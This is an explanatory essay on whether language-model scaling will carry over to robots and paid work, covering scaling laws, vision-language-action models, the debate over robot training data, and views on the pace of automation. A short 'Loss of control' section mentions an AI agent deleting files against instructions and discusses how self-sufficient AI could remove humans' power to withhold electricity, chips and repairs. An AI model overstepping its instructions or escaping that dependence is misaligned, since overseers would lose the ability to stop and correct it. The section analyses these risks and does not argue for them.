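# Will the scaling of language models extend to robots and general economic work, and what does that mean for human control?

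## What it would mean for scaling to extend to robots and to paid work

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. During training, the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a document. A computer compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the next prediction slightly better. Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by scaling them, which means using more parameters, text and computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, could translate or answer trivia questions without separate training for either, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Today's most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, write software and work through long sequences of tasks on a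 computer.

It is less clear how far this progress carries over to robots and to the broad range of paid work. Robots must handle friction, weight and objects that slip, and nobody has a collection of recorded movements comparable to the text on the internet. Most paid work is done in jobs that last for years, whereas a typical test of an AI model covers one short assignment. How far the progress carries over also bears on whether people could lose control of AI systems and fail to get it back.

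### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a measured rule for how a model's error falls as data, parameters or computing power grow. The error in question is usually the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts text that developers kept out of its training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in each of the three quantities, in some cases across more than seven orders of magnitude. A common version of the rule has a floor and two shrinking terms:

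L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A and B are positive constants that set the size of the two reducible terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly those terms shrink as N and D grow.

If a model has enough parameters that only the data term matters, and b is 0.3, the reducible error falls as D^-0.3. Halving that error takes about ten times as much data (2^(1/0.3)). Each further halving takes another factor of ten, so progress is predictable but requires far more data at each step.

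The value 0.3 lies between two published estimates. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a data exponent of 0.2849 in 2022. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart and got 0.3658. They traced much of the difference to fitting software that had stopped too early. Three halvings would take about 1,500 times as much data with the lower exponent and about 300 times with the higher one, so a detail of curve-fitting can greatly change a long-range forecast.

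The formula also covers only one training recipe, and better methods and data change its constants. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen roughly seven times faster, by about 0.156 a year. Along a fixed curve, steady growth in scale brings ever smaller gains, so this acceleration must have come from changed methods, a sudden jump in scale, or both.

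### Why lower error need not mean more finished tasks

Loss is an average over many small predictions, while a task either gets done or does not, and this difference sometimes favours scaling. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that if a model gets each step right with probability p and cannot repair mistakes, it completes t steps with probability p^t. At 99% per step, the chance of finishing drops to one half after about 69 steps; at 99.9%, after about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. Real models do not have a constant p, however. In the paper's experiments, models made more mistakes when the prompt contained their own earlier mistakes. Increasing model size did not fix this, but models that reason at length before answering did not have the problem.

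The difference can also work against scaling, because the predictions that improve may not be the ones a task depends on. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 language tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), however, cites a finding that loss does correspond to capability as long as the models learned from the same data. Both findings could be true, since loss could rank models correctly without showing how task scores will rise as it falls, which forecasters need to know.

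The gap is wider for robots. A robot policy is a program, usually a trained neural network, that turns what a robot senses into movements. Many policies are first trained to imitate people. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the commands, and the policy then learns to predict the commands. Its accuracy on these recordings measures how well it predicts only in situations the operator got into. Once the policy runs by itself, a small mistake can put the robot in a situation no operator got into, where the next mistake is likely to be larger.

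*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared prediction error with actual success on a cheap robot arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations and analysed 930 trials on the real arm. The policy with the lowest error on unseen demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. In 96% of its trials the arm never left its rest position, a failure that the error could not reveal because the people recorded in the demonstrations always moved. When Cowling cut the idle seconds from the start of the training recordings, success in a matched comparison rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70, an improvement that the prediction error had not indicated. These results come from one task on one arm, and policies with lower error ranked worse on success partly because the error covers different lengths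 of movement for different policies. Within each kind of policy, more demonstrations brought both lower error and more success.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Many current robot policies start from a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. An early example is *RT-2*, which Google DeepMind presented in July 2023. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) took models of up to 55 billion parameters, already trained on web images and text, and trained them further on a mix of web data and demonstrations collected with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. They wrote each movement as eight whole numbers, covering the gripper's change of position and angle, how far it opens, and whether the task is over. The model could then produce a movement much as it answered a question about a picture.

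When researchers told a robot running RT-2 to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, it carried the can to her photograph, though she appeared nowhere in the robot data. Brohan and colleagues acknowledged that the model's physical skills still came from the robot data, though web knowledge let it use them in new ways. RT-2 was also slow, with its largest version choosing one to three movements a second. According to Understanding AI, the ideal is about 50.

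A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy of this family, built on a vision-language model and trained to output movements. *SACQ* (2026), a paper on compressing VLAs, divides them into four parts. A vision encoder turns camera images into numerical features, a projector converts those features into a form the language model can use, a language backbone processes them together with the instruction, and an action head turns the result into movements. Most newer designs output a short run of movements at once, called an action chunk, so the robot doesn't have to wait for the model before every small motion.

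*ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a recent and unusually large example. Its backbone is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model with 552 billion parameters, used unchanged. The backbone processes the images and the instruction and outputs a sequence of features instead of text. The action head combines these features with the current state of the robot's joints. It starts from random numbers and refines them in four steps into a chunk of, for instance, 16 movements. The robot executes eight of these before the model processes new images. The head learned from demonstrations, by being trained to turn random noise into the movements a human operator had made. Computing one chunk takes about a fifth of a second on four data-centre processors.

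Parts of the action head are specific to an embodiment, meaning a particular robot body with its own joints, sensors and hands. A skill that a policy learned on one embodiment may fail on another.

General models can also run robots without becoming VLAs. In direct control, a general model chooses the robot's movements itself, with no trained robot policy. In hybrid control, it supervises, corrects or steers such a policy. Both need a harness, the software that connects a model to a robot or computer and determines what the model sees and can do, so a test score always measures the model and harness together. The model may also get better at a task from examples or feedback in its prompt while its parameters, or weights, stay the same, which is called in-context learning. Yu and colleagues point to studies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that tried direct control, hybrid control and learning from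 feedback with fixed weights.

### Three claims about robots

People who expect scaling to reach robots may mean different things. Some mean that the same general models will control them. If that is right, models trained on text, images and code already contain much of the knowledge a robot needs, and the remaining work is to connect those models to bodies. The cleanest test is to give a frontier model a camera view and a way to send commands, then count the tasks it finishes. If it succeeds, every improvement in frontier models would also improve robots to some degree.

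Others mean that the same recipe will work on robot data. A large network trained on enough recorded movement should improve along a predictable curve. This could be true even if no chatbot ever controlled a robot arm well. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* reports such curves, in the form of power laws whose coefficients vary with the task and the network's design. The harder problem is getting enough data. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens for the world's stock of good, accessible text, and notes that robotics has no equivalent. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team (2026), in *Physical AI*, cites a 2025 estimate that the largest teleoperation datasets held about a year of robot experience, while a person would need some 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a vision-language model.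 Companies have since collected well over a year of data. Generalist AI has reported more than 270,000 hours, or about 31 years of continuous recording.

For text, the factor of ten in the worked example long meant gathering more of what people had already written, but for teleoperation it means ten times the operator hours. *Physical AI* adds that robot recordings closely resemble one another, so ten times the hours may hold much less than ten times the information. Matthew Johnson-Roberson, a dean at Vanderbilt University, argued in a podcast interview that Vanderbilt (2026) reposted that robotics also still lacks the kind of simple learning objective that let language models scale so quickly.

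A third group expects automated AI researchers to solve robotics. These systems might invent learning methods that need far less data, or design better simulators and robot hands. This would require AI that is good at engineering, and enough experiments. It would not depend on AI being good at controlling robots directly, or on a favourable scaling law for robot data. Experiments on real robots are slow, since each trial takes minutes of someone's attention and a reset by hand. Simulation avoids some of this work. *Physical AI* describes an Nvidia project that generated the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours. It also describes a study of robots pushing objects in which the benefit of simulated data levelled off unless the amount of real data grew too.

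Evidence does not always fit neatly under these claims. On one simulated benchmark, Yu and colleagues got 87.8% success from their 552-billion-parameter backbone with 10 demonstrations per task, and 85.6% from a 2-billion-parameter backbone with 50 per task. General knowledge replaced much of the robot data, but not all of it. The two backbones come from different developers, so size may not fully explain the result.

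### Tasks, jobs and the economy

A robot that can do a task may not be worth paying for, but discussions of AI and work often generalize from tasks to jobs and from jobs to the economy. The same experiments include a real task, in which a two-armed robot plugs in a charger. It succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with the large backbone and 4 of 10 with the small one. Successful attempts took a median of 114 seconds and needed a rack of processors. A person can do it in a few seconds, so no employer would yet pay for a robot to do it.

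A job consists of many tasks, and somebody has to notice when one goes wrong. A worker who does each task with 95% reliability completes twenty in a row without a failure only about 36% of the time. People recover from most of their mistakes, so for a machine the ability to notice and fix errors can matter as much as raw accuracy. In Understanding AI's example, a mechanic repairing a faulty car engine has to gather clues, form a theory, try a repair and test it, and the limited memory of recent robot models is unlikely to be enough for that. For office work, the automation rate is closer to a measure of a whole job than a short test is. It is the share of complete projects in which AI work is judged at least as good as a paid professional's.

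Before AI can change the economy, firms have to find it cheaper than the alternative, trust it and reorganise around it. For robots, somebody also has to build and maintain the machines. But AI doesn't have to do any whole job to have large effects. If it did a third of the tasks in many occupations, employers might hire fewer people in each.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. An agent deleting files against instructions counts as loss of control only if people cannot readily stop the agent and take charge again.

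Robots matter for human control because AI now depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, which those people can withhold. Self-sufficient AI, which could keep itself running and growing without human labour, would remove that check, but it would need machines able to do a great deal of physical work. Paid work matters because organisations that hand tasks to AI also hand over passwords, budgets and authority, and may lose the staff who could take the work back. Neither is strictly necessary for AI to be dangerous, since a system without a body might still do serious harm through computers or through people who act on its behalf. People therefore disagree about how much the danger depends on robots.

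## Three views on whether scaling will reach robots

Even the best humanoid robots still struggle with ordinary buildings. A Quanta Magazine reporter asked the people behind Agility's Digit and Boston Dynamics' Atlas whether their robots could handle any set of stairs or any doorway (*Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff*, 2026). "Not reliably," said Jonathan Hurst of Agility. Scott Kuindersma of Boston Dynamics didn't think the problem was "totally solved". Investors have nevertheless put nearly $12 billion into humanoids in 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (2026).

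Optimists expect either general models or enough robot data to solve such problems. The roboticists Rodney Brooks and Ken Goldberg doubt that either will give robots human skill soon.

### General models will carry over

At present, a new frontier model does little for most robots. Michael explains why in *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress*, an essay published in August 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. The vision-language model inside a robot policy is usually small. The startup Physical Intelligence built its π0 policy on a model with 3 billion parameters, and the humanoid maker Figure uses one with 7 billion. This model has to understand the command and recognise the objects on the table. Once it does so reliably, a better model may not improve the robot's movements. But a better model may help more than Michael suggests, since the robot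 that Yu and colleagues trained to plug in a charger succeeded more than twice as often with a very large general model inside it.

Michael argues that frontier models could start to matter a great deal once they pass some threshold of capability. They might control robots themselves, but a humanoid needs hundreds to thousands of small corrections a second to stay upright, far more than today's frontier models can supply. Michael therefore thinks it more likely that frontier models will first make the decisions and call on a VLA or a simpler policy for each movement.

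Frontier models might also change how people train robot models. They could work out how real objects slide and bend, and build simulators accurate enough to replace most practice on real robots. They could recover the missing movement data from the huge stock of existing video, or invent training methods that need much less data. None of this would necessarily require much new real-world recording. A robotics company could then use a newly released frontier model to generate a realistic simulation and soon train a far better robot. A scaling law fitted to years of teleoperation data would not predict such a jump, so Michael concludes that extrapolating from robot data might underestimate future progress.

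Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, focuses more on how fast robot abilities could spread. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) notes the usual objections that a language model responds too slowly to control a robot and is poor at spatial and physical reasoning. He thinks these limits are "starting to melt away" with the newest models. Companies now do considerable engineering to customise a model for each type of robot. A general model running in a data centre could operate any connected machine, without new hardware, if the machine's software let it read the sensors and send commands. One update to the model could then improve both cars and factory arms. Isola acknowledges that dedicated systems still perform far better, that delays and unreliability remain, and that hackers might exploit the same connection.

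Michael gives the strongest reply to the essay's argument. He notes that AI agents that write software have been available for some time but have not yet dramatically sped up robotics, perhaps because progress depends on data that people have to collect by hand. Anthropic's tests are consistent with this. Its models improved most consistently from one generation to the next when a trained policy handled the physics, and they made progress with a humanoid only with such a policy. Someone still has to train that policy, usually with robot data or simulation.

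### Automated researchers will solve robotics

The hope that automated researchers will solve robotics depends on AI mastering research before it masters manual work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that this order is likely because research on AI covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work, leaves plenty of written records to learn from and takes place entirely on computers.

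The argument is plausible partly because much better learning methods must be possible. An 18-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 105,000 hours. Companies already own robot datasets of that length, yet no robot is nearly as good with its hands as a teenager. Computing power does not seem to be the constraint, because the largest models for handling objects are typically trained with about 1% as much of it as frontier models in other fields, according to Epoch AI's *Compute for robotic manipulation*. Better ideas might therefore improve robots a great deal. But the teenager also started with a well-evolved hand, reflexes and a sense of touch, which a better algorithm would not supply.

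Forethought itself expects robot technology to improve more slowly than AI algorithms. It estimates that algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years to double. Over a decade, that range means anything from a sixfold to a thousandfold improvement, so the estimate hardly narrows down how quickly robots would follow. Automated researchers would also need to check their ideas on real machines wherever simulators are wrong, and simulators are least reliable for contact between hands and objects.

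### The recipe works, but robots need their own data

Physical Intelligence (no relation to the Shanghai team of that name) believes that robot models will improve much as language models did. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, the company's researchers say they have to create the training data themselves. Generalist AI has made a similar bet with its 270,000 hours of recordings. The approach is commercially attractive because one method could cover many jobs. On Physical Intelligence's website, a customer that packs online orders says conventional automation couldn't handle odd items and floppy packaging, whereas a vision-language-action model (VLA) improves with more data instead of more engineering hours.

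Figure hopes to get much of its training data from video of people. In an announcement that Brooks quotes, the company argues that a humanoid can learn directly from everyday video of human activity because it sees and moves much as a person does. Tesla has adopted a similar plan for its Optimus robot, and its workers record chores with five cameras mounted on helmets and backpacks.

The roboticist Eric Jang used to think that home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (Jang, 2026) explains why he changed his mind. He now thinks a model can learn broadly from data that looks quite unlike the robot's own experience, and then needs only a little data from the robot to learn to control it. He roughly estimates that a typical dataset in 2026 contains a few million hours of first-person video, a few hundred thousand hours of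 data from hand-held grippers and some tens of thousands of hours of teleoperation. A polished demonstration on a particular robot may take only a few more hours of data. Jang also thinks that frontier models are becoming competent at robot tasks, so he agrees with both Isola and the data collectors.

### Where the data could come from

Companies disagree about which data to buy because the cheaper kinds contain less information about how a robot should move. Teleoperation is the most direct source, since it records movements the robot made, but every hour of data requires a robot and an operator. Operators often cannot feel what the robot touches, and Potter believes that only a fraction of their recordings are good enough for training. The largest open dataset has just 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything*.

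Hand-held grippers let people record demonstrations without a robot. A person picks things up with a copy of a robot's gripper while a camera films the task, and software works out the gripper's path through space. Hugging Face has released an open design for such a gripper, called Grabette, in the hope that many people will contribute recordings. The path suits a robot with a similar gripper, but it contains no information about using five fingers, and some robot arms may be unable to follow it.

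Video of people is cheaper still. In May 2026, the startup Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it could film the cleaners' hands and sell the footage to robotics companies. But objects often hide the fingers, and RAI Institute's *Handheld Robotic Data Collection* describes serious problems with the accuracy of hand tracking. Video also doesn't record how hard a person squeezes. Carnegie Mellon researchers have nevertheless used ordinary videos of people to train a multi-fingered robot hand to do a variety of real tasks (CMU Robotics Institute, *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data*). Physical Intelligence has reported that its robot models become able to learn from human video as they scale. If that continues, such video will become more useful.

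Simulation can produce years of practice in hours, and nearly every humanoid maker uses it to teach walking. Teaching robots to handle objects this way is harder. A simulated robot that moves at random may never hit a nail with a hammer, which leaves it with no success to learn from. In a 2017 experiment that Understanding AI describes, a robot model took 50 hours to learn hammering, even with points for intermediate steps such as touching the hammer. With 25 human demonstrations, it took about six. The simulator also modeled friction slightly inaccurately, and the model trained without demonstrations learned an awkward grip that probably would not have worked on a real hammer.

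Some researchers think they can overcome such errors by making the simulations extremely varied. The Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of practice in 94,200 simulated settings, and a robot trained on it could put a real apple on a real plate. The researchers did not attempt handling cloth or rope or fitting one part into another, where the physics is harder to model. Most experts whom Understanding AI interviewed doubted that simulation could be enough on its own.

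Robots at work might eventually be the best source of data. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says he expects a "self-improvement flywheel" in which useful robots collect data, the data makes them better, and more customers then want them. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, told Understanding AI that this has a chicken-and-egg problem, because a robot must already be fairly good before anyone will put it to work.

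### Brooks's argument from touch

Rodney Brooks has built robots for decades and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argues that companies like Figure and Tesla are collecting the wrong data, so collecting more of it won't help.

Brooks argues that humanoids make business sense only if they can take over human jobs without changes to the workplace, which requires hands about as capable as a person's. Companies hope to achieve this dexterity by training a large network on many examples, as developers did for speech recognition, image labelling and language. Brooks replies that in all three fields, engineers first put the raw signal into a form that suited learning. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, image networks use a structure modelled on animal vision, and language models receive text already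 divided into tokens. Much of this work built on older technology for recording and transmitting sound, pictures and writing, but no comparable technology exists for touch.

Brooks then argues that people need touch to use their hands well. He cites a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Biologists have found at least 15 families of neurons involved in touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including around 1,000 at each fingertip, and video captures none of these touch signals.

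Brooks also suspects that companies are training robots to do the wrong thing. A typical policy goes straight from what the robot senses to its next movement. When people take keys out of a pocket, they seem to follow a plan of finding the pocket, feeling for the keys and pulling them out, and they use touch to adjust it as they go. He concludes that even minimally dexterous humanoids are more than ten years from their first profitable use.

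This argument's weakest comparison is with language models. Text did need some preparation, but Brooks acknowledges that computers learn the tokens largely from statistics, with little human guidance. He also admits that language models' success surprised him, because he and many others had expected a machine to need some experience of the world to use language well. A reader of his essay asked whether enough video might surprise people in the same way.

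The match demonstration also leaves some room for doubt, because the woman, who had learned the task with feeling in her fingers, still managed to light the match without it. A machine that never had touch might learn to rely on other signals. Another reader pointed to Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. A person with normal touch can reach into a bag, recognise several unseen objects and pull out the right one, which is impossible without touch. When a third reader suggested adding other sensors, Brooks said he did not object to that and was arguing only against training with ordinary cameras. His main objection would therefore not apply to a robot with good artificial skin, and the ten-year delay depends on how long such a skin takes to develop.

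Brooks had also challenged humanoid makers with 15 tasks from a proposed robot Olympics, including hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (December 2025) described very difficult handling tasks that the company had solved by training its latest model further. These results are evidence against the strongest reading of Brooks's claim. But because the model needed extra training, they do not show the general dexterity that a replacement worker would need.

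Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, still expects the dexterity of robots in real use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. In a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he noted that nobody had yet demonstrated a robot that could find its way around almost any cluttered American home. He also thinks that people confuse a working prototype with a widely used product. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a German motorway, but driverless taxis still make up only a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco.

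### Goldberg's data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he doubts it will happen soon. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) compares the 100,000 years of reading and viewing in a vision-language model's training data with about one year of robot data. He took the larger figure from a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, one of the companies most committed to collecting data.

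The editorial does not show the calculation, but the text portion is easy to reconstruct. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. At that rate, a person reading nonstop would get through about 205 million tokens a year, or about 20 trillion in 100,000 years. Potter puts the training data of the biggest language models at tens of trillions of tokens, so Goldberg's figure is reasonable even without the images.

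A span of 100,000 years is 876 million hours. Robot datasets have grown quickly since Goldberg made the comparison. Scale AI, a data company, collected more than 100,000 hours of data in 2025, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*.

| Data | Hours | Years | How many times larger 876 million hours is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest dataset known to Goldberg | about 8,760 | 1 | 100,000 |
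| Scale AI | 100,000 | 11 | 8,760 |
| Generalist AI | 270,000 | 31 | 3,200 |
| First-person human video, by Jang's count | 1 to 9 million | 114 to 1,027 | 97 to 876 |

The companies and their critics disagree about whether to count the last row, which is not robot data. The size of the gap also depends on which language model is used for comparison. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take about 13 million hours to read, so companies may already have nearly that many hours of first-person video.

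Goldberg also writes in his editorial that, at current rates, a robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years. In an interview for The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he added that eight hours of teleoperation yield only eight hours of data. That is true for each operator, but companies could collect the data in far less than 100,000 years by hiring more operators. Recording 876 million hours, or 100,000 years, of data would take 438,000 people a year of full-time work. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, they would earn $17.5 billion, about one and a half times what investors put into humanoids in 2026. The robots and any useless recordings would add to the cost.

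It is much less clear that an hour of robot data is worth an hour of reading. In It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT*, the roboticist Chris Paxton assumes that a robot produces ten useful tokens a second, one for each camera frame. At that rate, one robot would need about 6,300 years to collect 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2. Paxton multiplies this by ten, because no robot does something informative all day, and rounds up to 70,000 years. A person could read 2 trillion tokens in under 10,000 years, so he counts an hour of robot time as about a seventh of an hour of reading.

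He then divides the 70,000 years by 1,000 robots, and by ten twice more for the help he expects from simulation and human video, which leaves 0.7 years. If simulation and video added nothing, the same fleet would need 70 years. But a real model turns each camera frame into hundreds of tokens, and if 100 of them were useful instead of one, the fleet would need less than a year even without simulation or video. Either set of assumptions is reasonable, and only experiments can narrow the range.

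No single conversion rate can be right for every task. Robots from Ambi Robotics, a company that Goldberg co-founded, have recorded 22 years of package sorting, which must be far more useful for learning to handle parcels than for learning to button shirts. A robot model that starts with knowledge from the web has less to learn from robot data. If Brooks is right, robots cannot learn some skills from any amount of these recordings, because the recordings leave out touch.

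### Combining learning with engineering

Goldberg proposes getting robots working with the help of older methods so that they can gather data on the job. Conventional engineering divides the problem into parts, such as calculating the joint angles that put the gripper in the right place or planning a path around obstacles. Engineers can test and repair each part separately, and can often guarantee how it will behave. A network trained to do everything at once offers no such guarantee. A company can therefore use learned models where the world is too varied for formulas and conventional software elsewhere.

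*Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) suggests that robots will continue to advance one application at a time. According to Goldberg, Waymo's driverless taxis and Ambi's sorting machines both collect data while doing useful work. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in to help, but the machines have still sorted more than 100 million packages. The data they collected helped the company move on to stacking, which is a very different skill. Goldberg has a financial interest in this approach, but the machines are real products that do useful work.

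It is still unclear how much each application helps with the next. Sorting and stacking parcels are both warehouse tasks that require little finger control. Jang's account of broad learning implies that experience should carry over to a much wider range of tasks. If it does, companies may need conventional engineering only for a short time.

### What would tell the views apart

The simplest experiment is to replace the general model in a robot system with a newer one and change nothing else. If the robot gets better at difficult movements, and not just at understanding instructions, Michael and Isola are right that progress in frontier models can carry over. If it improves only after further training on robot data, Physical Intelligence and Generalist have the better case.

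The main test of the data companies' view is whether robots get steadily better at handling unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places as the hours of training data increase. Their case would be stronger if cheap human video could replace most teleoperation. Goldberg would expect faster progress in narrow jobs, and would expect robots to still need conventional software to be reliable. Companies could check whether that software is needed by removing it from a working product and counting the failures.

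Researchers could test Brooks's claim with a task done out of the cameras' view, such as finding keys in the inner pocket of a bag. They could train the same robot with and without touch sensors and compare the results as they add data. Brooks would be wrong if the robot without touch caught up.

If automated research by AI systems were producing much better learning methods, the amount of real data a robot needs to reach a given success rate should fall quickly from year to year, even on unchanged hardware.

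## Two views on how much paid work AI will take over, and how fast

Much paid work needs no robot. Accountants, lawyers and programmers work mostly through a computer, so AI could take over much of what they do even if Brooks is right about hands. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued as researchers at Epoch AI that AI will spread through ordinary jobs until the economy grows perhaps ten times as fast as it does today. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect large effects, but think firms, professions and laws will need decades to adapt. Growth economists warn that the work AI cannot do may limit the value of the work it can do.

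### The case for broad automation

Training an accountant takes years and produces one accountant. Once a developer has a model that can do the job, running another copy takes only computing power. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. In October, Bye and Jason Li added that the computing capacity now under construction could support more AI agents than the US has workers.

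Copies of an AI agent would be worth much more if they could learn on the job. A new employee spends months finding out which customers pay late and whom to ask about an odd invoice. If an agent could learn and remember such things, a firm could give that knowledge to every other copy at once. In-context learning gives an agent some of this ability, but only while the relevant material is in its prompt.

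In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Barnett dispute the view, held by many people in the industry, that AI's largest benefits will come through scientific research. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private firms' research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research contributed about as much again, so research explains only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more buildings and equipment, and much of the rest from practice, better management and the spread of know-how.

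The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6% (an elasticity of about 0.6). They think 1% more research has roughly a fifth of that effect. They calculate that even if research caused every improvement in productivity, its elasticity would be about 0.3, half that of labour.

With an elasticity of 0.6, doubling the workforce without adding equipment would raise output by about half (2^0.6 is roughly 1.5). If firms then reinvested their earnings until they had twice the equipment too, output would roughly double. Larger economies also tend to develop better methods, which would raise output further and fund a still larger expansion. The human workforce cannot double in a few years, but companies might be able to double the number of AI workers that quickly, which is why Erdil and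 Barnett expect growth to accelerate.

They also doubt that AI will automate science before ordinary jobs. Of 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that only six could be done by abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, only one could. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials or preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI can do all of a scientist's job, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

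That argument is more convincing for medicine than for AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers. Erdil and Barnett reply that AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, so a large number of automated researchers would soon run short of chips. They acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of how much clever ideas can replace experiments.

Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have since co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. They expect an economy that doubles every year or two but reject the idea of an intelligence explosion, according to Metacast's page for their podcast interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Barnett expects the transformation much sooner than Erdil does, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. In a discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* on the forum LessWrong, either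 Erdil or Barnett agreed with a critic that AI would eventually match people at virtually everything, but replied that this did not make research the main source of AI's value, because the same AI could also do all the other work.

### The case that organisations set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society through the same slow process as electricity and the internet. They count both as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. In this process, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms decide to use the products, and the economy gradually reorganises around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster invention does little to speed up the economy's reorganisation.

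Narayanan often compares AI with the electrification of factories, as he did in an interview with O'Reilly. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners rearranged the whole factory because machines no longer had to stand near a central source of power. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but changes nothing else may also gain little.

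Much of a firm's know-how is also tacit, meaning that its staff have never written it down, so a model cannot learn it from the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan argued that AI now has to learn by doing. This is slow when each lesson requires a real customer or patient, and firms will limit the practice when mistakes are expensive.

Liability is another reason for caution. In a September 2025 guide to their argument, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from handing decisions to a chatbot. A hospital might keep a doctor in charge even if the AI were usually right, because the hospital would be liable for the errors. Some institutions fail to modernise even when the harm from delay is obvious. Air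 traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology.

Faster work does not always produce more of what people want, either. The guide notes that earlier software has already sped up many of the tasks AI is good at, so the delays are now elsewhere. In law, competition may cancel the gain. If opposing lawyers can each write twice as many motions, the case may take just as long and leave the clients no better off.

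In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, putting more weight on reform. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, if AI found promising drugs much faster, clinical trials would still take years. Sceptics often end their argument there, but Kapoor and colleagues ask whether simulated testing and different regulation could shorten the trials.

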